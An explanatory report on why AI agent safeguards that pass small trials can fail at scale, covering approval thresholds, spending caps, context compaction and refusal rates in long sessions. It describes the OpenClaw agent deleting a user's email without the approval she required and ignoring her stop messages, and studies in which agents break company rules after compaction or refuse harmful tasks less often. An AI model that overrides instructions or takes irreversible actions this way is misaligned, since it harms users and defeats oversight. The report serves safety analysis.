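# Testing AI agents at one scale and deploying them at another: whether safeguards carry over

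## What changes when an agent moves from a trial to live use

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as placing an order or deleting a file, and other software carries them out. Companies usually try an agent on something small before they trust it with real accounts, customers or money, and they add safeguards such as spending limits, approval prompts and caps on how fast it can act. Those safeguards may work in the trial but fail once the agent handles larger amounts. Engineers had the same problem in securities trading and in running internet infrastructure before agents existed.

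### The agent and its harness

People in the field disagreed for years about what "agent" meant. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, settled on a definition that many builders now share: an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is a function the model can request, such as searching a database, sending an email or paying an invoice. The model only writes text. On each turn of the loop, it reads the goal and the record of everything so far, then writes a request, such as one to pay $20 to a stationery shop. Ordinary software called the harness carries out the request, adds the result to the record and returns the record to the model. The loop ends when the goal is met or another stopping rule in the harness applies.

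Many safeguards are built into the harness. Others are run by the bank or the payment provider, and some are only a sentence in the model's instructions. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that anyone who tests "an agent" tests the harness and the model together, so a team that swaps the harness between the trial and live use has tested a different agent from the one it runs.

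Models read and write text in tokens, each about three-quarters of an English word. A model's context window is the most text it can take into account at once. Each turn of the loop makes the record longer, and a record of 100,000 tokens is about 75,000 words, roughly the length of a novel. Once the record outgrows the window, the harness has to cut or summarise part of it, which may never happen in a short trial.

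### Why rehearsals are small

A rehearsal is any trial of an agent before live use, such as a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule), a simulation, a test on a staging copy of a company's real system, or a small pilot. Many rehearsals take place in a sandbox, an isolated environment where actions have no outside effect. For example, the payments company Stripe offers software developers *Sandboxes*, where test payments never reach a card network.

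*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) sets out what each kind of trial cannot show by itself. A benchmark score supports no claim about behaviour outside the benchmark's protocol. Results from a simulator require separate evidence that the simulated world resembles the real one. Results from a testbed, a fixed arrangement of hardware and software for experiments, apply only to the workload and timing used in the experiment. The paper also proposes a weakest-link rule, under which a claim about deployment can be no stronger than the weakest evidence it depends on. Suppose a purchasing agent has an excellent record on realistic $20 orders. Under that rule, the case for trusting it with $400 orders can be no stronger than what its owners know about large orders, which may be nothing.

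Cost is one reason to keep trials small. Every run uses tokens, and somebody has to write the tasks and check the results. Anthropic advises teams to begin with 20 to 50 simple tasks, reasoning that early changes to an agent have large effects, which a small sample can detect. That seems right for comparing successive versions of an agent, but it was never meant to establish how the agent behaves on its two-thousandth run. Providers also limit test traffic. Payrix's *Sandbox Utilization Guidelines*, for example, allow 1,000 new transactions a day.

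*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that agents cannot be trained by trial and error on live databases and financial systems, whereas in a replica they can fail without irreversible harm. Circle, the company behind the digital dollar USDC, tells people who let agents trade from its wallets to "start with small amounts" and check their approach before scaling up. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber security agencies from five countries similarly advise keeping agents to low-risk tasks and widening their access and autonomy in phases. Each phase then serves as a trial for the next, so the question of whether safeguards will carry over arises at every step.

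Privacy concerns keep trial data small and often artificial. Stripe tells developers not to use real card details in tests, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn against ever giving an agent broad access to sensitive data. It is easy to make up a customer file with fifty tidy rows, but much harder to make up one as large and messy as the real file.

Some differences between trial and live use are unrelated to scale. Stripe's *Rate limits* warns that delays differ between the sandbox and live use because a live charge goes to a payment gateway, a step the sandbox only imitates. The six agencies warn that models may change their behaviour during an evaluation. Such differences can defeat a safeguard at any scale. The discussion below covers only the case in which the set-up stays the same and the numbers get bigger.

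### Which quantities grow

Six quantities usually differ between a trial and live use: the money at stake, the number of actions, the volume of data, the length of a session, the number of runs, and the scope of the agent's permissions. The scale ratio for each is the live value divided by the largest value reached in the trial. An agent that goes from $20 orders to $400 orders has a scale ratio of 20 for order size.

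A deployment has several scale ratios, which can change independently. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes an engineer who left a coding agent working from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m., and mentions another, at the software company Gusto, who had started 2,425 sessions since December. If the rehearsal had consisted of 50 tasks run once each, the second engineer's sessions alone would give a scale ratio of nearly 50 for the number of runs. Session length has a separate ratio, and even thousands of ten-minute rehearsal runs would not have covered the first engineer's seven-hour session.

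Permissions are harder to quantify. One can count the accounts an agent may pay from or the tables it may delete, but a single permission over the main database can carry more risk than a hundred minor ones. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners write that privileges "directly determine the level of risk" that agents can introduce.

### A limit that the trial never reaches

Suppose an agent buys office supplies and must ask a person to approve any purchase above $100. Its owners test it on $20 orders, find no problems, and then use it for $400 orders.

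The harness is supposed to ask for approval when the price of one order is above $100. No order in the trial cost more than $20, so the code that asks for approval never ran. The log would look exactly the same if someone had set the threshold to 1,000 instead of 100, or had left the rule out altogether. The trial shows that the threshold is not below $20, but it doesn't show what happens above $100.

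Mistakes of this kind are ordinary. Hamburg and Roman (2025), in *Boundary Value Analysis According to the ISTQB® Foundation Level Syllabus*, describe the typical faults as thresholds that programmers set too high, set too low or omit. They recommend testing at the threshold and right beside it, which for the purchasing agent means orders of $100.00 and $100.01. They also warn that rounding can hide a fault at the threshold. If a bank charges 1% of each trade, rounded to the cent, with a minimum of €1, the fee is €1.00 for trades of both €100.00 and €100.01, so testing those values cannot distinguish a correct program from a faulty one. The tester has to use trades of €99.49 and €100.50, where the 1% charge and the €1 minimum give different fees.

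A limit is binding when the system reaches it in practice, so that it changes what happens. Whether the $100 rule binds depends on the orders, and there are four combinations of rehearsal and live use:

| Largest order in rehearsal | Typical live order | The $100 rule in rehearsal | The $100 rule in live use |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $60 | silent | silent |
| $20 | $400 | silent | triggers on every order |
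| $150 | $60 | triggers | silent |
| $150 | $400 | triggers | triggers on every order |

Orders of $20 and $60 never trigger the rule, so the only danger is that somebody credits it with the clean record. Real limits can go untested for a long time. Stripe's *Issuing spending controls*, which apply to cards that businesses issue, include a default ceiling of $10,000 per payment. A company could go from $20 trials to $400 live orders and run for years without learning whether that ceiling works.

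When orders are $20 in the trial and $400 in live use, a fault in the $100 approval rule comes to light only after real money has been spent. Even a rule that works perfectly causes trouble, because a person must now approve every order. The rule is a soft limit, meaning that it warns or asks for confirmation and then lets the action go ahead. A hard limit stops the action, and whoever is acting cannot override it. Willison (2026), in *We’re going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything*, makes this distinction for cloud bills, where a hard cap cuts the service off and returns errors, while a soft cap sends a warning email. Since one click lets an order through, the approval rule's protection depends on how attentive the person clicking is.

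Users pay less attention to permission prompts as they see more of them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long required users' permission before it ran commands, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that they approved 97% of the prompts. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence of inattention. Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers that replaced one ordinary permission prompt per session with a prompt for a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this effect approval fatigue.

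The company was arguing for replacing the prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands and did no worse in long sessions. The testers also weren't risking their own code, and those who reached fifty prompts may have been the ones who click quickly anyway. The exact figures may therefore not apply to a purchasing department, but approvers there very probably also become less careful as prompts accumulate. The $20 rehearsal can't show this decline because the approver never sees a prompt. Even a rehearsal with three large orders would test the approver on only the first few prompts.

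The reverse case, with $150 orders in rehearsal and $60 orders live, is mostly harmless for order size, but it matters when the threshold itself differs between the two settings. Stripe accepts 25 requests a second in a sandbox and 100 a second live. If an agent sends 60 requests a second, spread over several kinds of operation, the sandbox rejects more than half of them and the live system accepts them all. Stripe discourages load tests in its sandboxes because they run into limits that production traffic would not meet. The difference also affects safety, because a malfunctioning agent that the sandbox held to 25 requests a second can make four times as many live, and its owners may have attributed its good behaviour in the trial to the agent rather than to the sandbox's limit.

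Deliberately lowering a threshold for testing can also be useful. The payments company Klarna sets lower rate limits in its test environment so that merchants can easily trigger them and see how their own software responds. It tells merchants not to use that environment to measure capacity. Similarly, testers could set the purchasing agent's approval threshold at $10 during the trial so that the $20 orders trigger the rule. This would not show whether the live threshold had been entered correctly.

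The owners have seen the rule act at its real threshold before it mattered only in the case where orders are $150 in rehearsal and $400 live. In that case, most of what can still go wrong comes from the volume of orders.

### One action and the total

The purchasing agent can also spend $450 without triggering the approval rule, by placing five orders of $90. This can happen without any intent to evade the rule, for example when a shop sells chairs one at a time. The $100 rule is a per-action limit, so it caps the size of each order but not the number of orders. If the limit is *L*, the agent can spend up to *n* × *L* across *n* orders without approval, and that total has no ceiling unless another rule sets one. Either a limit on total spending or a rate cap (a limit on how many actions the agent may take in a given time) would do this. With a rate cap of five orders a day, for example, unapproved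 spending cannot exceed $500 a day.

Payment companies that serve agents now offer both kinds of limit. Fireblocks caps each transaction and also caps hourly or daily spending, so the total stays limited however many calls the agent makes. It enforces both caps on its own side, not in the agent's code. An example in Circle's instructions for agent wallets sets limits of 100 USDC per transaction, 500 a day, 2,000 a week and 5,000 a month. Under those settings, a $400 order fails and the five $90 orders succeed, but a sixth on the same day fails because it would bring the total to $540. Changing the limits takes a one-time code that Circle sends by email, so an agent that can read that mailbox could change them. The test network does not support the limits, so an owner who wants to see the daily limit trigger has to use real money.

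European Union bank rules set a similar pair of limits for people making contactless payments. *Exemptions from strong customer authentication* lets a card payment of up to €50 through without an identity check if either the running total since the last check is no more than €150 or the number of payments since then is no more than five. The European Banking Authority (EBA) has confirmed that a bank may choose to count only the number of payments, in which case the total can exceed €150, since five payments of €50 come to €250. A limit on the number of payments is therefore not equivalent to a limit on their total, even if the two seem interchangeable at typical prices.

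A limit on total spending is also harder to enforce than a limit on price, because something has to keep count, and it may not count the way the owner expects. MetaMask's *Outflow policy*, a soft limit on what leaves an agent's wallet in any 24 hours, counts a $10 swap from one currency to a second and then to a third as $20, but it doesn't count certain signed permissions to spend. Stripe's daily card limits restart at midnight UTC, so a card can spend its full allowance at 11.55 p.m. and again ten minutes later. Stripe's totals can also lag behind the spending by up to 30 seconds. In a slow trial with one $90 order a minute, this lag would go unnoticed. At one order a second, up to $2,700 may be missing from the count at any moment, so the total can pass its limit by about that much. Overshoot is the amount by which a quantity passes a limit before the limit takes effect, and here it grows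 with the speed of spending even though the limit has not changed.

### Five ways in which scale matters

A safeguard that passed its trial can fail, or lose its value, at a larger scale for any of these reasons:

1. The trial never reaches the limit, so nobody finds out whether the limit works.
2. The agent or its harness behaves differently past a certain size, for instance once the record no longer fits in the context window.
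3. Enforcement takes time, and a faster agent gets more done before the limit takes effect.
4. Failures too rare to appear in a few dozen runs appear when the agent runs thousands of times.
5. Wider permissions make the same mistake do more damage.

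## An agent that lost its instruction when the inbox was larger

In February 2026 an AI agent began deleting email from the inbox of Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, although she had told it to wait for her approval. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that people run on their own computers and direct through a chat app. Before using it on her real inbox, Yue had used it for weeks on a small test inbox, where it suggested messages to archive or delete and then waited for her approval.

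Yue described the incident in posts on X, and Willison (2026) copied the main ones to his blog with a description of her screenshot. She had asked the agent to check "this inbox too" and suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The screenshot shows the agent running commands on her mail. A comment in one command describes a "nuclear option" of trashing everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of messages to keep. Another comment is "Keep looping until we clear everything old".

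At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked what was going on. She sent "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent kept issuing commands. She then ran to the Mac mini and killed the processes there. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports the loss of hundreds of emails. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete them. Neither mentions whether Yue recovered any messages from the trash.

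OpenClaw has an emergency stop. Its harness compares each incoming message with a list of phrases and halts the run if one matches. Readers later told Yue that a plain "stop" would have worked, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. Her own wording was apparently not on the list. Version 2026.2.24, released within days, added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", but the phrase must still be the entire message, according to the release notes from OpenClaw (2026), so "Stop don't do anything" would probably still fail. The model reads a message that doesn't match as ordinary text and may or may not act on it. Owners have no reason to try the emergency stop on an agent that always waits for approval, so Yue probably didn't learn during the trial which words worked.

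### How compaction works

Yue's explanation was that her real inbox was so large that it "triggered compaction", and that the agent lost her instruction in the process. Compaction means replacing the older part of an agent's record with a summary when the record grows too long. OpenClaw's *Session management deep dive* and OpenClaw's *Compaction* describe how the program does it:

1. The record grows. Every search result and every email the agent opens goes into the same record as the user's instructions.
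2. After each turn, the harness compares the length of the record with a threshold. The threshold is the model's context window minus a reserve for the next prompt and answer. The reserve is normally at least 20,000 tokens, so a model with a window of 200,000 tokens has a threshold of 180,000.
3. When the record passes the threshold, a language model writes a summary of the older turns. By default this is the same model that runs the agent. The most recent messages, about 20,000 tokens of them in the documented settings, stay as they are.
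4. The agent continues from the summary and the recent messages. The full history remains on disk, but the model no longer sees it.

All this happens silently unless the user has switched on a notice. Yue gave her instruction before the agent read the inbox, so it would have been in the older part of the conversation, which the model summarised.

A test with a small inbox never gets past the second step. If an email takes 500 tokens, a test inbox of 50 emails adds 25,000 tokens to the record, far below the 180,000-token threshold. A real inbox of 5,000 emails adds 2.5 million tokens, and the first compaction comes after about 360 emails. If each compaction leaves 25,000 tokens of summary and recent messages, the next one comes after another 155,000 tokens. The harness therefore compacts the record about fifteen times before the agent has read every email.

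OpenClaw's built-in method makes each new summary partly from the previous one, so a rule left out of one summary stays out of later ones unless the user repeats it. Even if a rule had a 90% chance of surviving each compaction, its chance of surviving all fifteen would be 0.9<sup>15</sup>, or about 21%.

Yue wrote that she "got overconfident" because the workflow had succeeded for weeks. Those weeks added more runs, but the longest run probably didn't get any longer. By default, OpenClaw starts a new session, with a fresh record, on the first message after 4 a.m. each day. A month of daily use on the test inbox would therefore produce about thirty short records, but the real inbox in the example above adds 100 times as much text as any of them contains.

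### How far Yue's diagnosis goes

The screenshot supports Yue's account that the agent acted on her mail and that her messages did not stop it, but she inferred that compaction removed the instruction. Her inference fits the commands, since the agent still had the job of clearing the inbox and a list of messages to keep, but acted as if nobody had to approve anything. The text of the summary would show whether the instruction was lost, but the press accounts don't quote it.

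When someone suggested that other instructions had encouraged the agent to be proactive, Yue replied that she had deleted all the ones she could find. She wrote that she might have missed one, adding, "that's the part I haven't figured out yet". A leftover instruction could have pushed the agent to act with or without compaction. Models can also become less reliable as a record grows, even when nobody removes anything from it.

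The agent's reply afterwards is poor evidence of whether Yue's instruction was still in its record when the deletions began. Windows Central reports that the agent admitted violating the instruction and apologised. But according to Tom's Hardware, Yue had just reminded it of the instruction when she asked what had happened. After reading such a reminder, a model can produce a plausible confession in either case.

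### An experiment with and without compaction

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave the same models the same requests with and without compaction. Chen's benchmark, ConstraintRot, has nine tasks. In each, the agent receives a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, then does a long stretch of ordinary work, and then gets a request it can't fulfil without breaking the rule. The agent answers with a single tool call. A program checks the call for the forbidden effect, such as an outside address in the recipient field, so the violation count doesn't depend on anyone's judgement.

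With the full record in view, none of the seven models broke a rule. After one compaction, they broke the rule in 30% of episodes. The rate was 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5, 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 4% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 0% for GLM-5.1. When Chen never gave the rule, the models took the forbidden action 47% of the time, since most of the requests were ordinary office work.

The main experiment's 1,323 episodes were split across seven conditions, so the 30% figure is based on 189 of them. Each model contributed 27 episodes per condition, three for each task. That is enough to show that compaction matters but too few to rank the models closely. DeepSeek's 59% is 16 episodes out of 27, and its true rate could plausibly be between about 40% and 75%. Chen also points out that DeepSeek did worse after compaction than with no rule (37%), but the difference is six episodes and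 could be chance. In a larger run with five of the models and twice as many repetitions, the overall rise was 37 percentage points (95% confidence interval 31 to 43).

The rise varied greatly from rule to rule:

| Forbidden action | Kind of rule | Rise in violations after compaction (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Sending an email in a language other than English | company rule | 67 |
| Emailing someone outside the company | company rule | 62 |
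| Buying something for more than $100 | company rule | 43 |
| Sending a status report by email | company rule | 43 |
| Running a database command outside the approved region | company rule | 33 |
| Deleting data from a live database | safety norm | 14 |
| Reading a private login key | safety norm | 10 |
| Disclosing a customer's social security number | safety norm | 0 |
| Switching off audit logging | safety norm | 0 |

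Training already makes models reluctant to leak social security numbers, so losing the written rule changes little. But models can't learn from training that a particular company wants approval for purchases above $100. That rule exists only in the record, and once it was gone, the agents made the purchase in 9 of 21 episodes. Training wouldn't make up for losing Yue's instruction either, because deleting old email is a normal thing for an assistant to do.

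### What happened to the rule

To check whether the missing rule explained the violations, Chen had a language model judge whether each summary still contained it. Agents broke the rule in 0% of the 90 episodes where the summary kept it and 38% of the 315 where it didn't. Those episodes include some from a separate set of tests in which planted text interfered with the summary. In a second check, three judges voted on 81 episodes, and agents broke the rule in 0% of the 18 where the summary kept it and 40% of the 63 where it didn't. Because 78% of the summaries in that check had lost the rule, the overall violation rate was 31%, close to the headline rate.

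These round figures make the judges look more reliable than they were. One of the three labelled every summary as having dropped the rule, and pairs of judges agreed on only 62% to 83% of cases. A more direct test used GLM-5.1, which broke the rule 60% of the time when given a summary that left it out. When Chen put the rule back into the same summary, violations fell to 0%.

GLM also obeyed the rule throughout an uncompacted record of 5,900 tokens, and Chen concludes from this that length was not the cause. That holds for these short episodes, but Yue's record may have been thirty times as long, and a test at 5,900 tokens can't show how a model treats an old instruction in a record that long.

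The next question was whether the fault lay with the model that wrote the summary or the model that acted on it. Chen paired three models in every combination, using the five company rules and 15 episodes per pair. The figures are the percentage of episodes with a violation:

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93 | 53 | 33 |
| GLM | 13 | 7 | 7 |
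| Claude | 60 | 53 | 47 |

GLM looked safe in the main experiment because its own summaries usually kept the rule. When it worked from DeepSeek's summaries, it broke the rule about half the time. The choice of summariser clearly made a larger difference than the choice of agent, but Chen's conclusion that violations depend on the summariser and not the agent is somewhat too strong. DeepSeek's summaries led to violations in 93% of episodes when DeepSeek acted on them and 33% when Claude did.

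OpenClaw lets users assign compaction to a different model from the one that runs the agent, including a small one on their own computer. If a short test ends before compaction runs, the owner has not tested that second model, however well the first one behaves.

### Short summaries and repeated summaries

Chen deliberately made the compaction harsh by giving the summariser a tight word limit, so keeping the rule meant leaving out details of the task. When Chen lowered the limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. For DeepSeek, violations rose from 20% to 65%.

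The 300-word end of that range is probably more realistic. Three hundred words are about 400 tokens, a tiny part of a 200,000-token window, so there is little reason for a harness to make summaries much shorter. The 30% headline rate may therefore overstate the damage from a single compaction in a real product. But 12% of the 300-word summaries still lost the rule, and a real summary has to cover far more work than Chen's short episodes contained.

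Repeated compaction makes violations more common. In another test, the violation rate rose from 0% with no compaction to 78% after four rounds. A long session on a large inbox can easily go through four rounds, so a test with only one may also understate the problem.

Among other ways of shortening a record, cutting off the oldest messages led to violations in 38% of episodes, and ordinary summaries in 26%. A method that always kept the oldest turn produced no violations, because the rule happened to be in that turn. That method would have been less useful to Yue if, as Tom's Hardware reports, she gave her instruction while the agent was already working through other accounts.

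Chen also tested the compaction tools in existing software for building agents, with 20 episodes for each combination. LangMem's summariser led to violations in 95% of episodes with DeepSeek and 70% with GLM, although GLM had kept the rule in Chen's own harness. The harness's instructions for summarising evidently matter, as well as the model that writes the summary. AutoGen, set to keep only recent messages, always dropped the rule, and DeepSeek then broke it in every episode.

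### Where the rule was written

The number of violations depended heavily on where the rule appeared in the record. Harnesses usually begin the record with a system message, a block of standing instructions that many harnesses do not compact. In tests with three models and the five company rules, Chen found no rise in violations when the rule was in a preserved system message. Violations rose by 50 percentage points when the rule was an instruction from the user, 45 when it was a memory entry and 33 when it was the output of a tool.

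Yue's instruction was an ordinary chat message, which is the most exposed of these positions. After the incident, the agent wrote a rule into its memory file to show the plan and get approval before acting. Tom's Hardware counts that file among the safeguards that survive compaction. Chen's 45-point rise for memory entries is compatible with this, because the memory entry in Chen's test was part of the conversation and the harness summarised it with everything else. A file on disk outlasts compaction, but the model sees the rule again only if the harness reloads the file or the agent opens it.

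### Re-inserting the rule

In Chen's remedy, called Constraint Pinning, the harness stores the rule's exact wording separately, so the rule doesn't depend on the summariser. After every compaction, the harness puts the wording back into the record and checks that it is there. The rules in the experiment took about 47 tokens each time, less than half a percent of a 10,000-token record. With pinning, all seven models went back to 0% violations.

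An agent that constantly sees a rule might also refuse things it is allowed to do. Chen tested this with permitted requests, such as a purchase below the limit or an email to a colleague. Agents with a pinned rule completed 99% of these requests, compared with 90% when the rule was only in the original record. Pinning also worked when the relevant rule was one of sixteen.

Pinning requires a rule that the harness can quote, so it doesn't cover expectations that nobody has put into words. A message late in the conversation that claimed to come from the operator and cancelled the pinned rule raised violations from 0% to 17%. Labelling the rule as one that the conversation could not override reduced this only to 10%. Both the rule and the cancellation reach the model as text, and it has no dependable way to tell who wrote which. Chen concludes that a genuine rule change has to come from outside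 the conversation.

Yue's instruction would also be awkward to pin because, unlike the company rules in Chen's tests, it is temporary. "Don't action until I tell you to" applies only until she lifts it in an ordinary chat message. The harness would have to detect that one sentence in a casual request was a standing rule, pin it, and later determine whether a reply such as "fine, go ahead" released the agent for one email, one inbox or everything.

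Pinning keeps the rule in the model's context but doesn't guarantee that the model will obey it. The 0% violation rate in the main experiment comes from 189 episodes. If the true rate were 1%, there would still be about a 15% chance of seeing no violations in that many. A limit that software enforces outside the model, such as a payment provider's spending cap, doesn't depend on the summary. For Yue, the equivalent would have been an email account that deleted nothing until she pressed a button.

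### What OpenClaw and Claude Code do now

OpenClaw has added protections since February, though not all of them are on by default. Version 2026.3.7 let owners choose which sections of AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions, the harness re-inserts after compaction (OpenClaw, 2026). The code change behind that setting, *feat(compaction): make post-compaction context sections configurable*, re-inserted two sections by default, "Session Startup" and "Red Lines". By July 2026 the documentation described re-insertion as off by default, so an owner who relied on the March default could have lost this protection with an update. Re-insertion also covers only what is in the file, so it would not have restored an instruction typed into the chat.

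Another protection is on by default. When the record comes within 4,000 tokens of the compaction threshold, OpenClaw runs a hidden turn in which the model writes anything important to a file. This would help with an instruction like Yue's if the model judged it important, but the same kind of judgement went wrong in Chen's summaries. OpenClaw also skips this step when the agent has read-only access to its working folder. The summariser is instructed to preserve identifiers exactly, which protects things like reference numbers but not a request to wait.

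In Claude Code, whether an instruction survives compaction depends on which file it is in. According to Anthropic's documentation, most of what the program loads at startup is reloaded automatically after compaction. Rules that apply only to certain folders are loaded when the agent opens a file there, and they are lost when compaction summarises the conversation. Anthropic advises users to put any rule that must persist in the project's top-level instruction file. A developer who tests a folder's rules in a short session would see them work and have no sign that they are less durable than rules loaded at startup.

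Anyone who runs OpenClaw can force a compaction without a large inbox by typing "/compact" in any chat. On a test inbox, the owner can tell the agent to wait for approval, force a compaction and then ask it to carry on. By default, a forced compaction is harsher than an automatic one because it keeps only the summary and no recent messages. But this test is also much easier in another way, because the summariser has 50 emails to condense instead of several hundred, which leaves plenty of room for the instruction. If the agent starts deleting mail, the owner has found the fault without losing real mail, but if it waits, the owner knows only that the instruction survived one easy summary.

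## Refusals measured in short and long sessions

A model's behaviour can also change in a long session even when its record is complete. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and they usually test this by making one such request at the start of a fresh session. A deployed agent may get the same request after hours of other work, with 100,000 tokens already in its record.

OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards were more reliable in short exchanges and that parts of the safety training "may degrade" in long ones, but it gave no measurements. Researchers have since measured the effect in agents and found that refusals can become either more or less frequent in longer sessions.

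### Harmful tasks with up to 200,000 tokens of padding

The *AgentHarm* benchmark (2024) tests whether agents will carry out harmful tasks, such as making a fake video of two politicians and posting it as real. The tools are imitations, so nothing is posted. The score depends on how much of the task the agent completes, so an agent that agrees to a harmful task but completes little of it gets a low harm score.

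In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave four models these tasks with between 1,000 and 200,000 tokens of padding added. They used the easiest version of each of the benchmark's 44 public tasks, with step-by-step instructions and a hint about which tool to call first, so that any failures would come from the padding and not the task's difficulty. The padding was random tokens, fiction, Wikipedia articles on a related topic, or descriptions of other tasks that the model should ignore. They placed it either before the task, like a record of earlier work, or after it, as if the user had kept adding material.

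The main results are for random tokens placed after the task:

| Model | Refusals of harmful tasks as padding grew | Success on benign tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | rose from about 5% to nearly 40% | fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | fell from about 80% to 10% or 40% | fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | dipped slightly, then jumped near the limit of its context window | fell by 10 percentage points |
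| GPT-5 | stayed very high | stable up to 10,000 tokens, the longest padding in this test |

Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate fell by at least half, but it has two end figures because the paper is inconsistent. The abstract gives a rate of about 10% at 200,000 tokens, while the results section describes it as half the original 80%, which would be 40%. On 44 tasks, those rates would mean about 4 or about 18 refusals.

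### When a refusal is only confusion

GPT-4.1-nano's increase in refusals may reflect lost ability rather than greater caution, because its success on harmless tasks fell by half over the same range. A cautious agent would refuse the harmful tasks and still carry out the harmless ones. Faced with a task followed by 200,000 tokens of noise, a model may reply that it can't help, and the language model scoring the reply may count that as a refusal. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals. At 800,000 tokens GPT-4.1-nano refused less than at 200,000, while its ability kept falling.

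The same caution applies to Grok 4 Fast's drop in refusals, because by 200,000 tokens the agent could no longer complete even the benign tasks. An agent that doesn't refuse a harmful task can still fail at it, and Grok probably failed at many of the tasks it stopped refusing. DeepSeek's much smaller shift may matter more in practice, because up to 50,000 tokens DeepSeek stayed nearly as capable as before while refusing slightly less often and scoring slightly higher on harmful tasks.

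Some refusals also came only after the agent had called at least one tool. These were a small share of all refusals, but the share grew as sessions got longer, especially for Grok. For example, an agent might look up someone's home address and only then refuse to send them a threatening letter. A test that records only whether the agent refused would count that run as safe.

The experiment covered only four models, three of them through an intermediary that may apply its own safety filters. It also used random tokens, which don't look much like the tool results and files that fill a working agent's record.

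### Ordinary work that made agents safer

*The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (Sun, Liu and Weng, 2026) uses a benchmark called SODA, which has 400 harmful requests across 16 simulated settings, such as a bank account, an email program and a hospital records system. Before each harmful request, the agent completes 0 to 20 ordinary tasks with the same tools. In the bank setting, for example, it might check a balance and pay some bills before the user asks it to commit fraud. Claude Opus 4.6 then judges from the full record of the session whether the agent did harm or tried to.

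All seven models were safer after twenty tasks than at the start. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each handled safely:

| Model | First task in the session | After 1 task | After 5 tasks | After 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6 | 39 | 55 | 58 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 24 | 46 | 53 | 62 |
| Qwen3-4B | 44 | 46 | 58 | 73 |
| Qwen3-30B | 59 | 62 | 75 | 79 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 53 | 60 | 63 | 67 |
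| Gemma 4 4B | 62 | 68 | 72 | 75 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 83 | 88 | 90 | 92 |

The average gain was 25 percentage points, and about three-quarters of it came within the first five tasks. On AgentHarm, the benchmark Hadeliya and colleagues used, twenty earlier tasks raised the safe share by an average of 23 points.

After real work, the agents' scores on two tests of ordinary tool use never fell by more than 4 points, and some rose, so confusion doesn't explain these gains. Sun and colleagues also tried keeping the ordinary requests in the record but replacing the agent's work with a short agreeable reply, such as "Sure, I can help". Llama-3.1-8B then handled 92% of harmful requests safely, far more than after real work. But its score on one tool-use test fell from 78% to 50%, because the record had led it to answer in plain text instead of calling tools. The 92% therefore overstates its judgement,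 since an agent that doesn't call its tools can't do much damage with them.

The ordinary requests seem to account for most of the improvement in safety. Adding them to an otherwise empty conversation raised safety by 17 points on average, compared with 8 points for adding only the agent's replies. Length alone had inconsistent effects. Twenty exchanges of random text raised Qwen3.5-9B's safety score from 53% to 77% but slightly lowered Qwen3-30B's, and twenty empty exchanges lowered Qwen3-30B's from 60% to 50%.

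Sun and colleagues suggest that ordinary tasks gradually activate an "agent persona" that makes the model more cautious. The evidence is indirect. They found that the numbers a model computes internally as it starts to answer fall into separate safe and unsafe regions, and that the numbers for the same harmful request move towards the safe region as earlier tasks accumulate. This shows that the change is visible inside the model, but not that a persona causes it. The system message and list of tools already identify the model as an agent at the start, and adding a safety instruction raised safety throughout without closing the gap between short and long sessions.

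The researchers recommend giving an agent five to ten harmless tasks before exposing it to users. For these models, a test that opens with the harmful request underestimates how often they refuse such requests later in the session. The test still accurately measures how they respond to a harmful first request, which matters because every live session has a first request.

### Why the two experiments may disagree

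The two experiments have no model in common, and they differ in several other ways that could each account for the disagreement.

One difference is the position of the harmful request. In Hadeliya and colleagues' main results, the request comes first, and up to 200,000 tokens separate it from the point where the model has to act. In SODA, the request is the last thing the model reads. Other work suggests this distance matters. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) studied models that read both images and text and found that they refused less as tool results piled up after a harmful request. When the harness repeated the original request and image, every model refused more often. Hadeliya and colleagues likewise found that padding reduced ability less when it came before the task than when it came after.

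The material between the start of the session and the request also differs. SODA's history consists of legitimate work with the tools the agent will be asked to misuse, which may help it see that the harmful request is out of place. Random tokens give the agent no legitimate work to compare the request with. A history can also have the opposite effect. *History Anchors* (2026) covers records in which an earlier unsafe action steers the model towards more of them.

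Newer models may not get the benefit that Sun and colleagues found. *The Memory Trap* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 after harmless sessions in which the user had asked it to put speed first. When the agent could see the full transcripts, it took unsafe actions about as often as it did with no history. The rate rose when the agent kept only its own notes on those sessions, in one comparison from 18% to 30%.

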